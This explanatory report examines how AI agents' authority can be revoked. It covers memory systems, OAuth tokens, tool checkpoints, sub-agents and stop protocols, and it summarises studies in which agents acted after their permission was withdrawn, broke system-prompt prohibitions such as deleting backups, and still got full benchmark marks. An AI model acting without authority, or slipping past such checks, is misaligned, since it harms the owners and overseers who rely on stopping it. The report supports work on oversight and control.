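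The models had little chance of getting it right, because the mark is a label attached to the record and applications normally pass only the record's text to the model. The model therefore receives two contradictory policies and nothing to show which is current. The old policy also tended to use more absolute language, which helped it reach the top of a search that ranks records by similarity to the question.

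| Defence | Trials with the unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Telling the model to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Checking the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Filtering out revoked records before the model reads anything | 0% |

Telling the model to disregard superseded facts achieved little because it wasn't told which facts those were. With Gemma 3, the unsafe rate rose from 38.9% to 43.3%. Even the 18.1% makes the check on actions look better than it should, because the researchers gave it the text of the revoked policies, which a real deployment might not have.

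For those trials the researchers had written the revocation mark themselves. They also tried feeding the systems plain prose announcing the change, which is closer to what the distributor's owner does when he sends a message. In that mode:

- cognee, langmem and mem0 stored both policies and did not record a revocation in any of the nine scenarios.
- Zep recorded it in six, but doesn't show the mark to the application, so the application can't filter on it.
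- Graphiti recorded it in four and does show the mark, but returns the revoked record anyway unless the application asks it not to.

The 43.1% figure can't be used to forecast how deployed agents will behave, because it comes from nine scenarios that the researchers wrote and from two configurations, one of which a user gets only by changing a setting. In the plain-prose trials, the unsafe rate was 10% on Graphiti but 45% on Zep. The comparison within mem0 is the strongest part of the study, because turning off a single setting, its usual filter, raised the number of unsafe actions from none to 341 on identical data.

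Agents sometimes take an unsafe action even when the system prompt expressly forbids it. They did so in 12.9% of trials across five scenarios with such a prohibition, though a single scenario about deleting backups accounted for 83 of the 116 violations. In the other four scenarios, the prompt did not forbid the unsafe action, and agents took it in 81.0% of trials. These figures don't show that the prohibition caused the difference, because the two groups used different scenarios, actions and amounts of irrelevant text, and the researchers never ran the same scenario with and without the prohibition. Several of the forbidden actions, such as deleting audit logs, are also ones that a model might refuse without being told.

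Filtering can fail if the agent writes to the memory as well as reading it. Shen and colleagues let agents that had followed a revoked policy save their decision in Graphiti as an explicit record. The system treated that record as current, so the filter kept it, and new agents took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs. When Graphiti's ordinary process selected what to store, few such records survived and the figure was 7.5%. The distributor's agent could cause the same problem with its order history, since ten orders logged after 10:00:00 would look to a later session like evidence that buying was still allowed.

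A second AI agent that checks the first adds little protection if both read the same memory. In 354 runs where the first agent had taken the unsafe action, a reviewing agent that asked its own question chose the same action in 341.

### Messages that arrive in the middle of a task

Several studies look at a more direct case, in which the user's message arrives while the agent is working and has not yet been lost in a summary. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built a test called InterruptBench from 165 web tasks, including shopping, map searches and forum posts. Six models worked on each task, and the researchers inserted a new message at 60% of the length of an uninterrupted run. The message added a requirement, corrected a mistake or removed a detail.

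The researchers use "retraction" to mean removing a detail from a request, not withdrawing permission to act on it. A user who asked for a cheap red kettle might say that the colour no longer matters, and the agent should then keep looking for a cheap kettle. The agent succeeds by finishing the revised task, but an agent whose authority has ended has to stop work even if the task is unfinished.

After a requirement was added, Claude Opus 4.5 completed only about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, and Mistral Large 3 only about 23%. These figures include failures to do the task at all as well as failures to take in the message, so they don't mean that Opus ignored 45% of its messages. The results for corrections are more informative because they show that a late message can change what such a model does. Agents that never received the correction hardly ever succeeded, while Opus succeeded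 more than half the time after receiving it. These results are for 2025 models.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested newer models on something much closer to a revocation. Five models worked through 18 tasks that made lasting changes to records on local services. The system prompt allowed a change only while the owner's approval and its conditions still held. After the agent's first step, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Some agents received no signal, some received a factual notice, and some had a tool for looking up the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without authority.

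| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Three of the five models almost never went ahead after a notice. The two weaker ones, Qwen and Gemma, did so more often, but for different reasons. In 12 of its 15 failures, Qwen had issued the change together with its first step, before any notice could arrive, so it was not disobeying one. Gemma's failures are harder to explain this way. It went ahead in 8 of the 32 comparisons where the notice came before any change reached the service.

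The status tool's benefit depended largely on how often the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs and almost entirely stopped acting without authority. Sonnet looked it up in 12 runs and improved only somewhat. Gemma did so in 6 and Qwen in none, and neither improved much. So even if a provider says its agent "can check" whether a customer has withdrawn permission, the agent may still not check.

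The good results are limited evidence because the tasks were short and synthetic, and the prompt spelled out the rule. Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's service declined to process many of its runs. The obedience may also partly reflect general caution. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in only 4 of 215 cases that carried an explicit warning that the permission was invalid, but it also refused all 54 harmless cases, and an agent that cautious would be of little use even while its permission was valid.

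Santos-Grueiro also ran three customer-service tasks from an established benchmark, in which a revocation took effect just before the agent was due to change a customer's account. When agents made the change anyway, the benchmark's scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database. A developer relying on that score would not learn that the agent had acted without permission.

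### Remembering who granted what

An agent can obey "stop buying" by remembering that one instruction, but when a company grants and withdraws many permissions, the effect of a withdrawal can depend on an earlier grant that seemed to make no difference at the time. In an example from *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), an organisation gives a manager program permission to export data, and the manager passes that permission to a worker program. In a second version, the organisation also gives the worker permission directly. The worker may export data in both versions, but if the organisation then revokes the manager's permission, the worker has to stop in the first and may continue in the second. A summary that records only "the worker may export data" leaves out the direct grant, so it can't be used to work out whether the worker has to stop.

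Choi and colleagues prove that such hidden differences multiply quickly. With *N* agents and one kind of permission, the number of situations that look identical now but call for different decisions after some later revocation is at least

2^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2)

For two agents that gives 2, the two versions of the story. For ten agents it gives 2^45, or about 35 trillion. The system needs to store only 45 yes-or-no facts to tell them apart, but it has to keep the right ones.

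The researchers then tested models on pairs of such stories, counting a pair as correct only if the model got both versions right. GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right when given the full history, but none when given an extract of at most 256 fragments. No model could have done better with the extract, because it was identical for the two versions of each pair and the right answers were opposite.

Models that kept their own notes did better than that but not well. Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 updated a written memory after every eight events, then answered correctly on 57 and 61 of 96 pairs. With an accurate ledger of who had granted what, they got 94 and 88 right. The ledger would have fitted into the space allowed for the notes, so lack of room did not cause the difference. Some wrong answers also came despite good notes. In one group of tests, Gemma answered only 15 of the 30 pairs correctly where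 its notes had passed the researchers' checks.

Choi and colleagues also put a separate program between Qwen and the export system to check each request against the ledger. In 128 runs with this program, Qwen made eight unauthorised attempts, and the program blocked them all. In another 128 runs without it, Qwen again made eight unauthorised attempts, and all of them went through. The program blocked the attempts without improving Qwen's judgement, so it works more like cancelling a credential than telling the agent to stop.

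### Receipt as a legal test

Under a receipt test, the provider's authority ends at 10:00:05, when the owner's message enters its system. The test suits a business whose staff read their messages and remember them, but software may obey a message at 10:02:00, lose it when its context is compacted at 10:05:00, and then resume buying until its token expires at 10:15:00.

| What the program does with the message | Orders after 10:00:00 | Unauthorised if receipt counts | Unauthorised if the message must be in the model's context |
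|---|---|---|---|
| Reads it at 10:02:00 and stops for good | 10 ($4,000) | 9 ($3,600) | None |
| Reads it and stops, but loses it at 10:05:00 and resumes | 60 ($24,000) | 59 ($23,600) | None |
| Reads it at 10:02:00 and carries on | 75 ($30,000) | 74 ($29,600) | 65 ($26,000) |

The last column shows why a court shouldn't define notice by what is in the model's input when it places each order. That definition would make the 50 orders placed after 10:05:00 authorised because the program had lost the revocation. The receipt test avoids this because a revocation still counts as received if the program later loses the text.

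Receipt is also much easier to prove, because a log of the queue shows when the message came in. To prove what was in the context for the order at 10:07:02, the parties would need the exact text that the host program sent to the model, and the provider may not have kept it. Yue's exchange with her agent suggests that asking it afterwards would not help.

The test can't assure the owner that the buying has stopped. A human buyer who receives notice tends to obey it, since she remembers the message and may have to pay for what she does next. Software can receive notice and still not obey it. In the table's middle row, the owner would see the orders stop at 10:02:00 and might receive an acknowledgement. He would have ended the provider's authority, but he would probably still owe his suppliers for 60 orders, 50 of which the agent placed after appearing to obey.

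The case for the receipt test is weaker if the distributor chose the memory system and turned off the filter for expired records, perhaps to keep a fuller purchasing history, just as it is weaker if the distributor chose queued delivery. The message would still have arrived at 10:00:05, but the provider could fairly say that the distributor had caused the program's failure to act on it.

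## How long does a revoked credential keep working?

If a supplier's ordering system rejects the AI agent's token, the order fails, even if the revocation is no longer in the model's context. Suppose the distributor's owner cancels the token at 10:00:00 as well as sending his message. The orders might stop within seconds or continue until 10:15:00, depending on how the suppliers check tokens.

### How a supplier checks a token

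Many online services handle tokens through OAuth 2.0, a family of standards that lets a program use someone's account without having the password. The organisation that creates the tokens is the issuer. In the running example, assume the issuer is an identity service that the distributor uses and its suppliers trust. A token then goes through four steps:

1. The owner signs in to the issuer and approves the AI agent's access to the suppliers' ordering systems.
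2. The issuer creates a token and sends it to the agent's host program.
3. The host program attaches the token to every order the model requests.
4. The supplier's system checks the token and accepts or rejects the order.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two common designs for the last step. In one, the token is only a reference, which the supplier has to look up with the issuer each time. In the other, a self-contained token carries the details of the permission, so the supplier can decide without contacting the issuer.

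A supplier typically makes two checks on a self-contained token. It first checks the signature, which the issuer computed from the token's contents with a secret key. The supplier does this with a matching public key, which it can download once and keep, and the check fails if anyone has altered the contents. The supplier then compares the token's expiry time with the clock.

Neither check can detect a revocation. When the owner cancels the token, the issuer changes a record in its own database, but the agent's copy doesn't change. At 10:01:50 the signature still matches the contents and the clock hasn't reached 10:15:00, so the supplier's system accepts the order, no matter how long ago the owner cancelled the token.

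The expiry time therefore matters a great deal, and it can be long. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, gives an example token that lasts 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes. At the distributor's pace, that is enough time for 500 orders totaling $200,000.

### Cancelling the token with its issuer

RFC 7009, the OAuth standard for cancelling tokens, is mainly meant for programs that no longer need a token, for example because the user has logged out. The issuer refuses the request unless it comes from the program that received the token. The account owner would therefore need the AI agent's own software to send the request, which is a problem if the owner is trying to stop that software. The standard mentions that owners can also withdraw permission in other ways, and in practice the owner would probably look for a button on the issuer's website.

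He could easily cancel the wrong thing. Tokens often come in pairs, an access token that the agent shows to suppliers and a refresh token that its host program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. Under the standard, cancelling an access token may or may not cancel the refresh token, depending on the issuer's policy. If it doesn't, the next order fails, the host program fetches a new access token, and the agent resumes buying a moment later. The opposite mistake is possible too. An issuer must support cancelling refresh tokens but only "should" support cancelling access tokens, so the owner might prevent all future renewals while the current access token keeps working until it expires. (The running example's token can't be renewed, which is why 10:15:00 really is the end of it.)

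The issuer's reply doesn't always show whether a token has been cancelled. Lodderstedt and colleagues specify the same success code for a token the issuer has just cancelled and for one it doesn't recognise. If the owner's software submits a mistyped token, it gets the success code even though the real token still works. If the reply is that the service is unavailable, the software must assume the token still exists and try again later. If the agent is placing five orders a minute, each minute of retrying costs $2,000.

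Even a successful cancellation may take time to reach all the issuer's servers. Under the standard, issuers should minimise this delay, but there is no maximum.

### How the supplier finds out

If the token is a reference, the supplier learns of the cancellation at the next order, because it has to look the token up. If the token is self-contained, the supplier needs another way to find out, or the issuer has to give the token a short lifetime.

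The supplier can check whether a token is valid by sending it to the issuer. Under Richer's standard, RFC 7662, the issuer replies with a field called "active", which is either true or false. "True" generally means that this issuer created the token, nobody has revoked it and it hasn't expired. "False" means the token isn't valid, but the reply doesn't include a reason, so the supplier can't tell whether the distributor has withdrawn its permission.

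To save traffic, a supplier may store the reply and reuse it. Richer warns that this leaves a window in which a revoked token still works. A supplier that stores each reply for a minute effectively checks once a minute, however many orders it accepts. Turning storage off closes that window but requires a query for every order.

Alternatively, the issuer can send a signal to every supplier as soon as the owner cancels, and each supplier adds the token to its blocklist. There was no standard way to do this in 2013, but the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that writes online identity standards, has since published a framework for sending such signals between companies. A supplier whose system is down when the signal arrives may miss it, so the issuer has to keep sending it until the supplier confirms receipt.

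If tokens expire quickly, nobody has to tell the supplier about a revocation. The issuer creates tokens that last perhaps two minutes and renews them for as long as the permission stands. After the owner revokes the permission, the issuer refuses the next renewal.

A limit on the number of uses works similarly, except that the token runs out after a set number of orders instead of minutes.

### How many acts can follow a revocation

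*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) derives an upper limit on what an agent can do after a revocation under each of these methods. Parakhin, a data engineer at the identity company Okta, borrowed the reasoning from computer processors. Each processor core keeps its own copy of data from shared memory, and when one core changes the data, the others may keep using old copies for a while. A token is likewise a copy of a permission as it stood when the issuer created the token.

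In the formulas, *v* is the agent's speed in operations per unit of time. Parakhin also simulated an agent that performed 100 operations per "tick" (an arbitrary unit of simulated time) and whose permission ended at the start.

| Method | Most operations after revocation | Setting in the simulation | Unauthorised operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed revocation | *v* × network delay | 5 ticks | 500 |
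| Periodic checks | *v* × (network delay + checking interval) | 1 + 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Expiry | *v* × token lifetime | 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Limit of *n* uses | *n* | *n* = 50 | 50 |

Pushed revocation, periodic checks and expiry each stop an agent with a revoked credential after a certain amount of time, so an agent that works twice as fast can do twice as much before the signal arrives, the next check takes place or the token expires.

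A limit on uses stops the agent after a set number of operations. Suppose the issuer creates a token for *n* uses, and the owner revokes it after the agent has made *k* of them. The agent can still perform *n* − *k* operations, which is at most *n*. It must then return to the issuer for a new token, and the issuer refuses because it has recorded the revocation. A faster agent reaches that refusal sooner but gets no extra operations.

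The reasoning is sound, but the simulation adds little evidence for it. Parakhin chose the parameters, and the simulated agent worked at a fixed pace, so all ten runs of each method gave identical results. The results match the formulas because both rest on the same assumptions. The 120-fold difference between expiry and the use limit also follows directly from the settings, and halving the token's lifetime would have halved it. The comparison is slightly uneven because it uses a network delay of one tick for periodic checks and five for pushed revocation. With a delay of five ticks, periodic checks would have allowed 2,800 operations.

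In Parakhin's simulation of a bank, where ten agents worked much more slowly along a chain of delegated permissions, the use limit did no better than expiry. Pushed revocation allowed about 15 unauthorised operations on average, expiry 30, a 60-use limit 32, and periodic checks 35. Expiry did well partly because the tokens had only 20 of their 120 ticks left at revocation. The use limit applies to each credential separately, so several agents with their own credentials can together perform more operations than any one of them could.

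### The distributor's ten uses

The distributor's AI agent places one order every 12 seconds, which is slow compared with Parakhin's. The table applies the formulas to a revocation that the issuer records at 10:00:00, with a network delay of five seconds. The last column shows the same methods if a software fault makes the agent place an order every second.

| Method | One order every 12 seconds | One order every second |
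|---|---|---|
| Pushed revocation | 1 ($400) | 5 ($2,000) |
| Check once a minute | 6 ($2,400) | 65 ($26,000) |
| Expiry at 10:15:00 | 75 ($30,000) | 900 ($360,000) |
| Limit of 10 uses | 10 ($4,000) | 10 ($4,000) |

These figures are maximums, rounded up to whole orders. The average for the use limit would be about half the maximum, because the owner is as likely to revoke near the end of a ten-use token as near the beginning. The expiry figure uses the 15 minutes the token had left, whereas Parakhin's formula uses the full lifetime, because in the worst case the owner revokes just after the issuer creates the token.

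At the agent's normal pace, the use limit is worse than both pushed revocation and a check once a minute. It is better than expiry at 10:15:00, but only because 15 minutes is a long time. The agent takes two minutes to place ten orders, so a two-minute token would also limit the loss to $4,000.

A use limit helps when the agent unexpectedly speeds up. At one order a second, a two-minute token would allow 120 orders worth $48,000, while a ten-use token would still allow only ten. The ten-use limit is tighter than a check once a minute if the agent orders more often than every 6.5 seconds, and tighter than pushed revocation if it places more than two orders a second. But if the agent places only one order a week, a ten-use token could last ten weeks. The sensible design is to set both a time limit and a use limit, and end the token when it reaches either one.

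Parakhin recommends against credentials limited only by time for any agent that performs more than about ten operations a second. The distributor's agent is 120 times slower than that, yet its token exposes the distributor to $30,000 of unwanted orders. Speed alone is a poor guide to which agents need a tighter limit, since a purchasing agent can do serious damage with one order, while a trading program might make a thousand harmless price enquiries a second.

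The same objection applies to counting uses. Parakhin acknowledges that the method limits the number of operations and not their effect, so an agent under hostile control could use its remaining operations to do the most harm. An agent with ten uses left might buy ten $400 lots of flour or ten $40,000 ovens. The issuer could limit a purchasing agent's total spending instead, so that a token with a $4,000 limit allows the ten orders of flour but not one oven.

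A use limit also requires someone to count the uses. In Parakhin's simulation the agent counts its own, which is no protection if the agent is faulty or someone has copied its token. If each supplier counts separately, a ten-use token allows ten orders at each supplier. For a distributor with eight suppliers that is 80 orders, more than the agent has time to place before 10:15:00, so the limit would have no effect. The issuer could keep a single count, but then every supplier would have to contact the issuer for every order, and might as well check for revocation at the same time.

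### A checkpoint in front of the tools

The provider could also keep the count, if every order passes through one program. That program can check the agent's permission before releasing each order, and suppliers don't have to change anything. Surapani and colleagues argue for deciding permission at each tool call instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start. In their review of 89 sources, they named enforcement at the time of the call as one of the main unresolved gaps.

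*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents such a program for coding agents, called PORTICO. It manages permissions that an agent needs for only part of a task. In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it through to a second. The agent starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it requests the second file, PORTICO checks a contract that someone wrote for the task, finds a rule that allows the request, and issues a temporary "handle" for reading or editing that file. Once the tests pass, PORTICO closes the permission and removes the handle from the options that the model receives. If the model tries the old handle anyway, PORTICO rejects the attempt before anything happens to the file.

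To test this, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same points but never withdrew them. Both systems completed the tasks equally well and made the same decisions until a permission was closed. After that, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse a closed permission, while the comparison system allowed all 10. In a separate test of six file writes that relied on closed permissions, PORTICO blocked every write and the comparison system allowed them all.

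The comparison system allowed every attempt because Santos-Grueiro designed it not to revoke anything. So the test shows that PORTICO enforces a closure and that the agent still finished its work. It doesn't show how often agents try to use old permissions on their own.

Hiding actions the model had no current permission to take also reduced futile attempts. PORTICO blocked 67 proposals when those actions were hidden, and 84 when the model could see a broad range of actions that included them. No forbidden action went through in either case.

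For the distributor, the main benefit is that nobody has to remember to revoke the permission. The provider could let the AI agent buy flour until the warehouse holds 200 sacks, and the permission would then close automatically. The owner's stop message could also close it. If that message took five seconds to reach the checkpoint, at most one more order would go through, even if the model still had 10 orders left in its batch.

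PORTICO's guarantees hold only if every action passes through it. If a copy of the agent were running elsewhere, suppliers would still accept the token from it until 10:15:00, and the sub-agent would need its own checkpoint. PORTICO also can't take back actions it has already allowed. Santos-Grueiro tested it with one request at a time. If several requests are in progress at once, the program has to check again immediately before each action takes effect. Otherwise, an order approved at 10:00:04 might go out at 10:00:09, after the permission has closed.

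### What frequent checking costs

More frequent checks mean more traffic. The distributor's agent places 300 orders an hour, so checking every order takes 300 queries an hour. A ten-use token takes 30 renewals an hour, and a 15-minute token takes four. Even 300 queries an hour is trivial for one customer, but a supplier with 10,000 such customers would send about 830 queries a second to check every order.

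Parakhin estimates that a limit of 50 uses would require an extra exchange with the issuer for 2% of operations, and a limit of 10 uses for 10%. Below about five uses, the overhead approaches that of pushed revocation, and the method loses much of its appeal. The overhead is greatest for very fast agents, which are also where a use limit helps most. A purchasing agent that waits 12 seconds between orders has plenty of time for an exchange that takes milliseconds.

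Dependence on the issuer is a more serious drawback. Suppose the issuer's service fails for ten minutes when nobody has revoked anything. The AI agent has 50 orders to place in that time, worth $20,000. If the suppliers check every order and refuse whatever they can't verify, all 50 fail. A ten-use token allows at most ten orders before the agent needs a renewal it can't get. A 15-minute token might stay valid for the whole failure, or it might expire at the start and block all 50 orders.

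The suppliers could instead accept orders whenever the issuer doesn't answer. The distributor could then keep ordering during an outage, but a token revoked at 10:00:00 would keep working for as long as the issuer was down. Anyone who wanted to keep using a revoked token would also have a reason to attack the issuer.

Which mistake is worse depends on what the agent does. A bakery that misses one flour delivery can usually reorder later, but a bank can't easily recover a payment to a thief, and a hospital may not be able to wait for its supplies. A supplier could also treat orders differently, for example by accepting $400 lots during a failure but holding back a $40,000 oven.

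OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to release, including a way to stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that does this for research jobs across the company. OpenAI chose to have the models' output stop if that system goes down.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains that the software running the model checks whether a job may continue when the job next requests output. The report attributes the 35-second delay to a temporary store of earlier approvals, which is much like a supplier's stored reply. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and aims to stop jobs immediately.

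At the distributor's pace, 35 seconds is enough time for three orders, worth $1,200 in total. But the 35-second figure covers only OpenAI's own research jobs. The services it sells run on a different architecture with their own emergency procedures, according to 凤凰网. The figure also measures how fast the company can stop a model, which is different from cancelling a credential.

### Standards for AI agents' credentials

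*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (OpenID Foundation, 2025), by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, distinguishes in its summary between what developers can already use to secure today's agents and the problems that more autonomous agents will raise, such as how to delegate authority and how to control access for very large numbers of agents. The paper proposes credentials limited by "execution counts", an idea Parakhin later analysed. It also describes revocation as "largely unsolved", in a phrase Parakhin quotes, when a token's holder can make a narrower copy for another program without contacting the issuer. The issuer has no record of the copy, so it can't add the copy to a list of tokens to refuse.

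The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, already has a standard for exchanging one token for another. Parakhin cites IETF drafts, including one that describes how to carry an identity and its permissions from one organisation's systems into another's, and one that would add AI agents to a standard companies use to manage accounts across different services. Parakhin argues that work on delegation has concentrated on setting up chains of permission and paid much less attention to revoking them. The account standard could help if it let the distributor switch off an agent everywhere in one step and each supplier acted on the change promptly.

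In its response to NIST's request for information on AI agents, a community group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) said it was concentrating on the mismatch between what people expect of agents and what developers have built. The distributor's owner would likewise expect a token to stop working when he cancels it. But the OAuth standards let the issuer decide how quickly its servers learn of the cancellation, and let each supplier decide how long it reuses an old reply about whether the token is valid. An owner who wants a definite limit, such as 30 seconds, has to get the issuer and each supplier to agree to it by contract.

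## What happens to sub-agents and work already under way?

Suppose a contract obliges every supplier to reject the AI agent's token within 30 seconds of its cancellation. The sub-agent would keep buying, because it has its own token and nobody has told it to stop. It would place 30 orders worth $12,000 by 10:30:00.

Agency law has rules for human sub-agents, so we start with the human buyer again. This time she has hired an assistant, who places one order a minute.

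### Who may appoint a sub-agent

Under section 3.15(2) of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent may appoint a sub-agent only if she has actual or apparent authority to do so. The buyer has actual authority if the owner told her to hire help. If he insisted that she place every order herself, and did nothing to suggest otherwise to anyone else, the assistant isn't a sub-agent at all. (A supplier might still be able to hold the distributor to the assistant's orders, if the owner had been paying for them.)

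Some designs for AI agents have a similar rule. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for credentials tied to secure hardware, lets an AI agent delegate a task only if its mandate allows delegation. The sub-agent's mandate can't cover services or actions that the agent's doesn't, and it can't expire later. The distributor's arrangement breaks the expiry rule, because the sub-agent's token outlasts the AI agent's by 15 minutes. If both tokens had expired at 10:15:00, the sub-agent would have placed 15 orders instead of 30.

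Section 3.15(1) makes the assistant an agent of both the buyer and the owner, so either of them can tell her to stop. It also makes the buyer responsible to the owner for what the assistant does.

### When the first agent's authority ends

If the owner then dismisses the buyer without telling the assistant, the Restatement's black-letter rules don't specifically address whether the assistant's authority also ends.

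The assistant's authority should last until she has notice of the buyer's dismissal. Section 3.15 makes her the owner's own agent, so the notice rule in section 3.10(1) should apply to her too. The owner has told her nothing, and she still reasonably believes that he wants the orders placed. One could argue that her authority ends at once, because section 3.15 defines a sub-agent as someone who performs functions that the first agent "has consented to perform", and a dismissed buyer has no functions left to share.

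The notice reading seems better. Otherwise every order the assistant placed would breach her duty to the owner, and she would have no way of knowing. The third Restatement avoids that result even when an individual principal has died. The buyer's notice shouldn't count as the assistant's either, since an agent's notice ordinarily counts against her principal, not the reverse. The owner still has some protection, because the buyer is responsible for the assistant. If the buyer reads her dismissal at 10:02:00 and goes home without telling the assistant, the owner can hold the buyer responsible for the orders that followed.

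The assistant may also have notice without being told. If she sees the buyer leaving with a box of belongings, she should at least ask whether the owner still wants flour. He may still want it if he dismissed the buyer because the assistant was doing all the work.

### Acts that already bind the principal

Under section 2.01, an agent's authority is judged "at the time of taking action that has legal consequences for the principal". If the buyer agreed to a purchase at 9:59, when she had authority, the distributor is bound even if it revokes her authority at 10:00, because the contract already exists.

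The rule is harder to apply when an agent's act takes effect later, which is unusual for a human buyer but routine for software. Suppose that at 9:55 the buyer gives a courier 30 sealed orders to deliver to a supplier, one a minute from 10:01. She had authority when she handed them over, but each order binds the distributor only once the supplier receives and accepts it. If she can't recall the courier, the natural view is that she acted at 9:55, with authority. If she can recall him by telephone and doesn't, she is at least in breach of her duty to follow the owner's instructions from the moment she has notice.

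### How software leaves work behind

Things an AI agent sets up can outlast the program that created them. The agent can leave a message in a queue for another program to collect later, set a timer, or ask a supplier's system to notify it when flour drops below a certain price. It can also reserve 50 sacks of flour and leave the purchase to be confirmed, or use its token to obtain another token for a helper.

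Work under way can also include retries after failures. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a program may be unable to determine whether an operation succeeded, and that a retry may then repeat it. If a supplier's confirmation is lost at 9:59:58, a retry routine could send the same $400 order again after the owner has revoked the authority behind it.

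What a revocation can still prevent depends on how far an action has got. Park and Siddique (2026), in *Architectural Requirements for Supporting AI Agents on the Internet*, a work-in-progress document submitted to the IETF, describe tasks that move from proposed to accepted to executing before they succeed, fail, expire or are cancelled. They also want systems to separate authority to begin a task from authority over a task that a service has already accepted. Adding the commit point gives four stages. ("Accepted" here means that a service has taken on the job, which is different from a supplier accepting an offer in contract law.)

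| Stage | A flour order at this stage | What a revocation can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The AI agent has chosen the flour but sent nothing | Stop it, if the program checks before sending |
| Accepted | A scheduling service holds the order for 10:20 | Stop it, if the revocation reaches that service or the supplier |
| Executing | The supplier's system is processing the order | Stop it only if the system checks permission again before the commit point |
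| Committed | The supplier has confirmed the sale or captured the payment | Nothing, though the supplier may agree to a cancellation or return |

The commit point can be hard to see from outside. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, calls it the "effect frontier", the last point at which anything can prevent the effect, and notes that it may come before the system reports the operation complete. An owner may therefore be too late to stop an operation that still shows as "processing" on his screen.

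After that point, undoing an order is a new action that needs its own authority. An owner who withdraws every permission at 10:00:00 also withdraws the AI agent's permission to cancel orders and arrange returns, so he may want to leave those two permissions in place.

### Three signs that the work has stopped

Zhu and Wang's *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* opens with a case in which an AI agent's work can continue after the agent has stopped. The agent has put a message in a durable queue (one that survives a restart) and made a reservation with another company. The person in charge then cancels the task and gets a successful reply, revokes the agent's token, and sees that its process has exited. But the queue had already accepted the message, so a remote program can still collect it and turn the reservation into a purchase.

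All three signs were accurate, but none of them covered the queue:

- The reply to the cancellation shows that one service received the request or tried to carry it out. Under MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools, and A2A, a standard for connecting AI agents to each other, cancellation is a request for cooperation and doesn't guarantee that the work has stopped.
- Revoking the token stops later uses of that token. The job in the queue may never present it again, because the queue's owner checked permission when it took the job.
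- The exit of the process shows that one program on one machine has ended.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested widely used agent frameworks and found effects landing after cancellation.

Deleting the remote program would stop the purchase, but it might also stop work that someone else has authorised. In Zhu and Wang's example, the program also works under a separate permission from another party. If it served both the distributor and a neighbouring bakery, deleting it would stop the bakery's orders too.

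### Closing every route in order

Zhu and Wang's remedy is a protocol, a fixed sequence of steps for all the services involved to follow. Each permission has a version number, and every task, message and token carries a record of the permission it relies on.

1. *Stop new grants.* The issuer permanently retires the current version. From then on, it refuses to create, renew, extend or pass on any authority under that version. At the same moment it fixes the list of services that could still act, and the list of messages already sent between them.
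2. *Place a barrier at every service that can act.* Each service on the list starts to reject actions that rely on the retired version. The barriers can't all go up at once, so some actions may get through in the meantime. Each service must produce a receipt for every such action, showing from its own log that it accepted the action before its barrier went up.
3. *Account for messages in transit.* Every message has a unique identifier, and every one sent must match exactly one outcome: a listed service accepted it, a barrier rejected it, or it expired.
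4. *Report the result.* The answer is stopped, not stopped or unknown.

The third step is needed because two accurate reports can together lead to a wrong conclusion. The distributor's system may report that it has nothing waiting to go out, then send an order a moment later. The supplier may report that it has received nothing just before that order arrives. Both reports are true, but neither includes the order. Using identifiers is safer than counting messages, since a missing message and a duplicate would cancel out in the total.

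If even one order is known to be live, the answer is "not stopped", even when other information is missing. If nobody has found a live order but a service hasn't replied, the answer is "unknown", and waiting longer doesn't change that. Zhu and Wang prove that this is unavoidable when a service offers neither a complete list of its work nor a barrier. Such a service looks the same from outside whether or not it holds a delayed order, so anyone who reports "stopped" will sometimes be wrong.

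"Stopped" here means only that the retired permission can't produce another effect at the listed services. Some programs may still be running, and the earlier purchases may not have been reversed.

### What the tests found

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases. In the most useful ones, a worker program had already scheduled an action when the researchers intervened. When they only cancelled the task, the worker acknowledged the cancellation, but the action still took effect in both runs. When they retired the permission without placing a barrier, the action also took effect in the only run. When they retired the permission and placed a barrier, the barrier rejected the action in both runs. Further runs gave the same result after a restart and with a second process that had started from out-of-date records.

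All 17 cases produced the results the researchers had specified in advance. A separately written checker gave the same result in every case and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

This is evidence that the program works as designed on one computer, with harmless records standing in for purchases and no outside company taking part. A barrier that rejects retired permissions will naturally stop an action that relies on one, so the harder question is whether real services would install such barriers and keep complete lists. A supplier that takes orders by email has neither, so the distributor's answer for that supplier would be "unknown".

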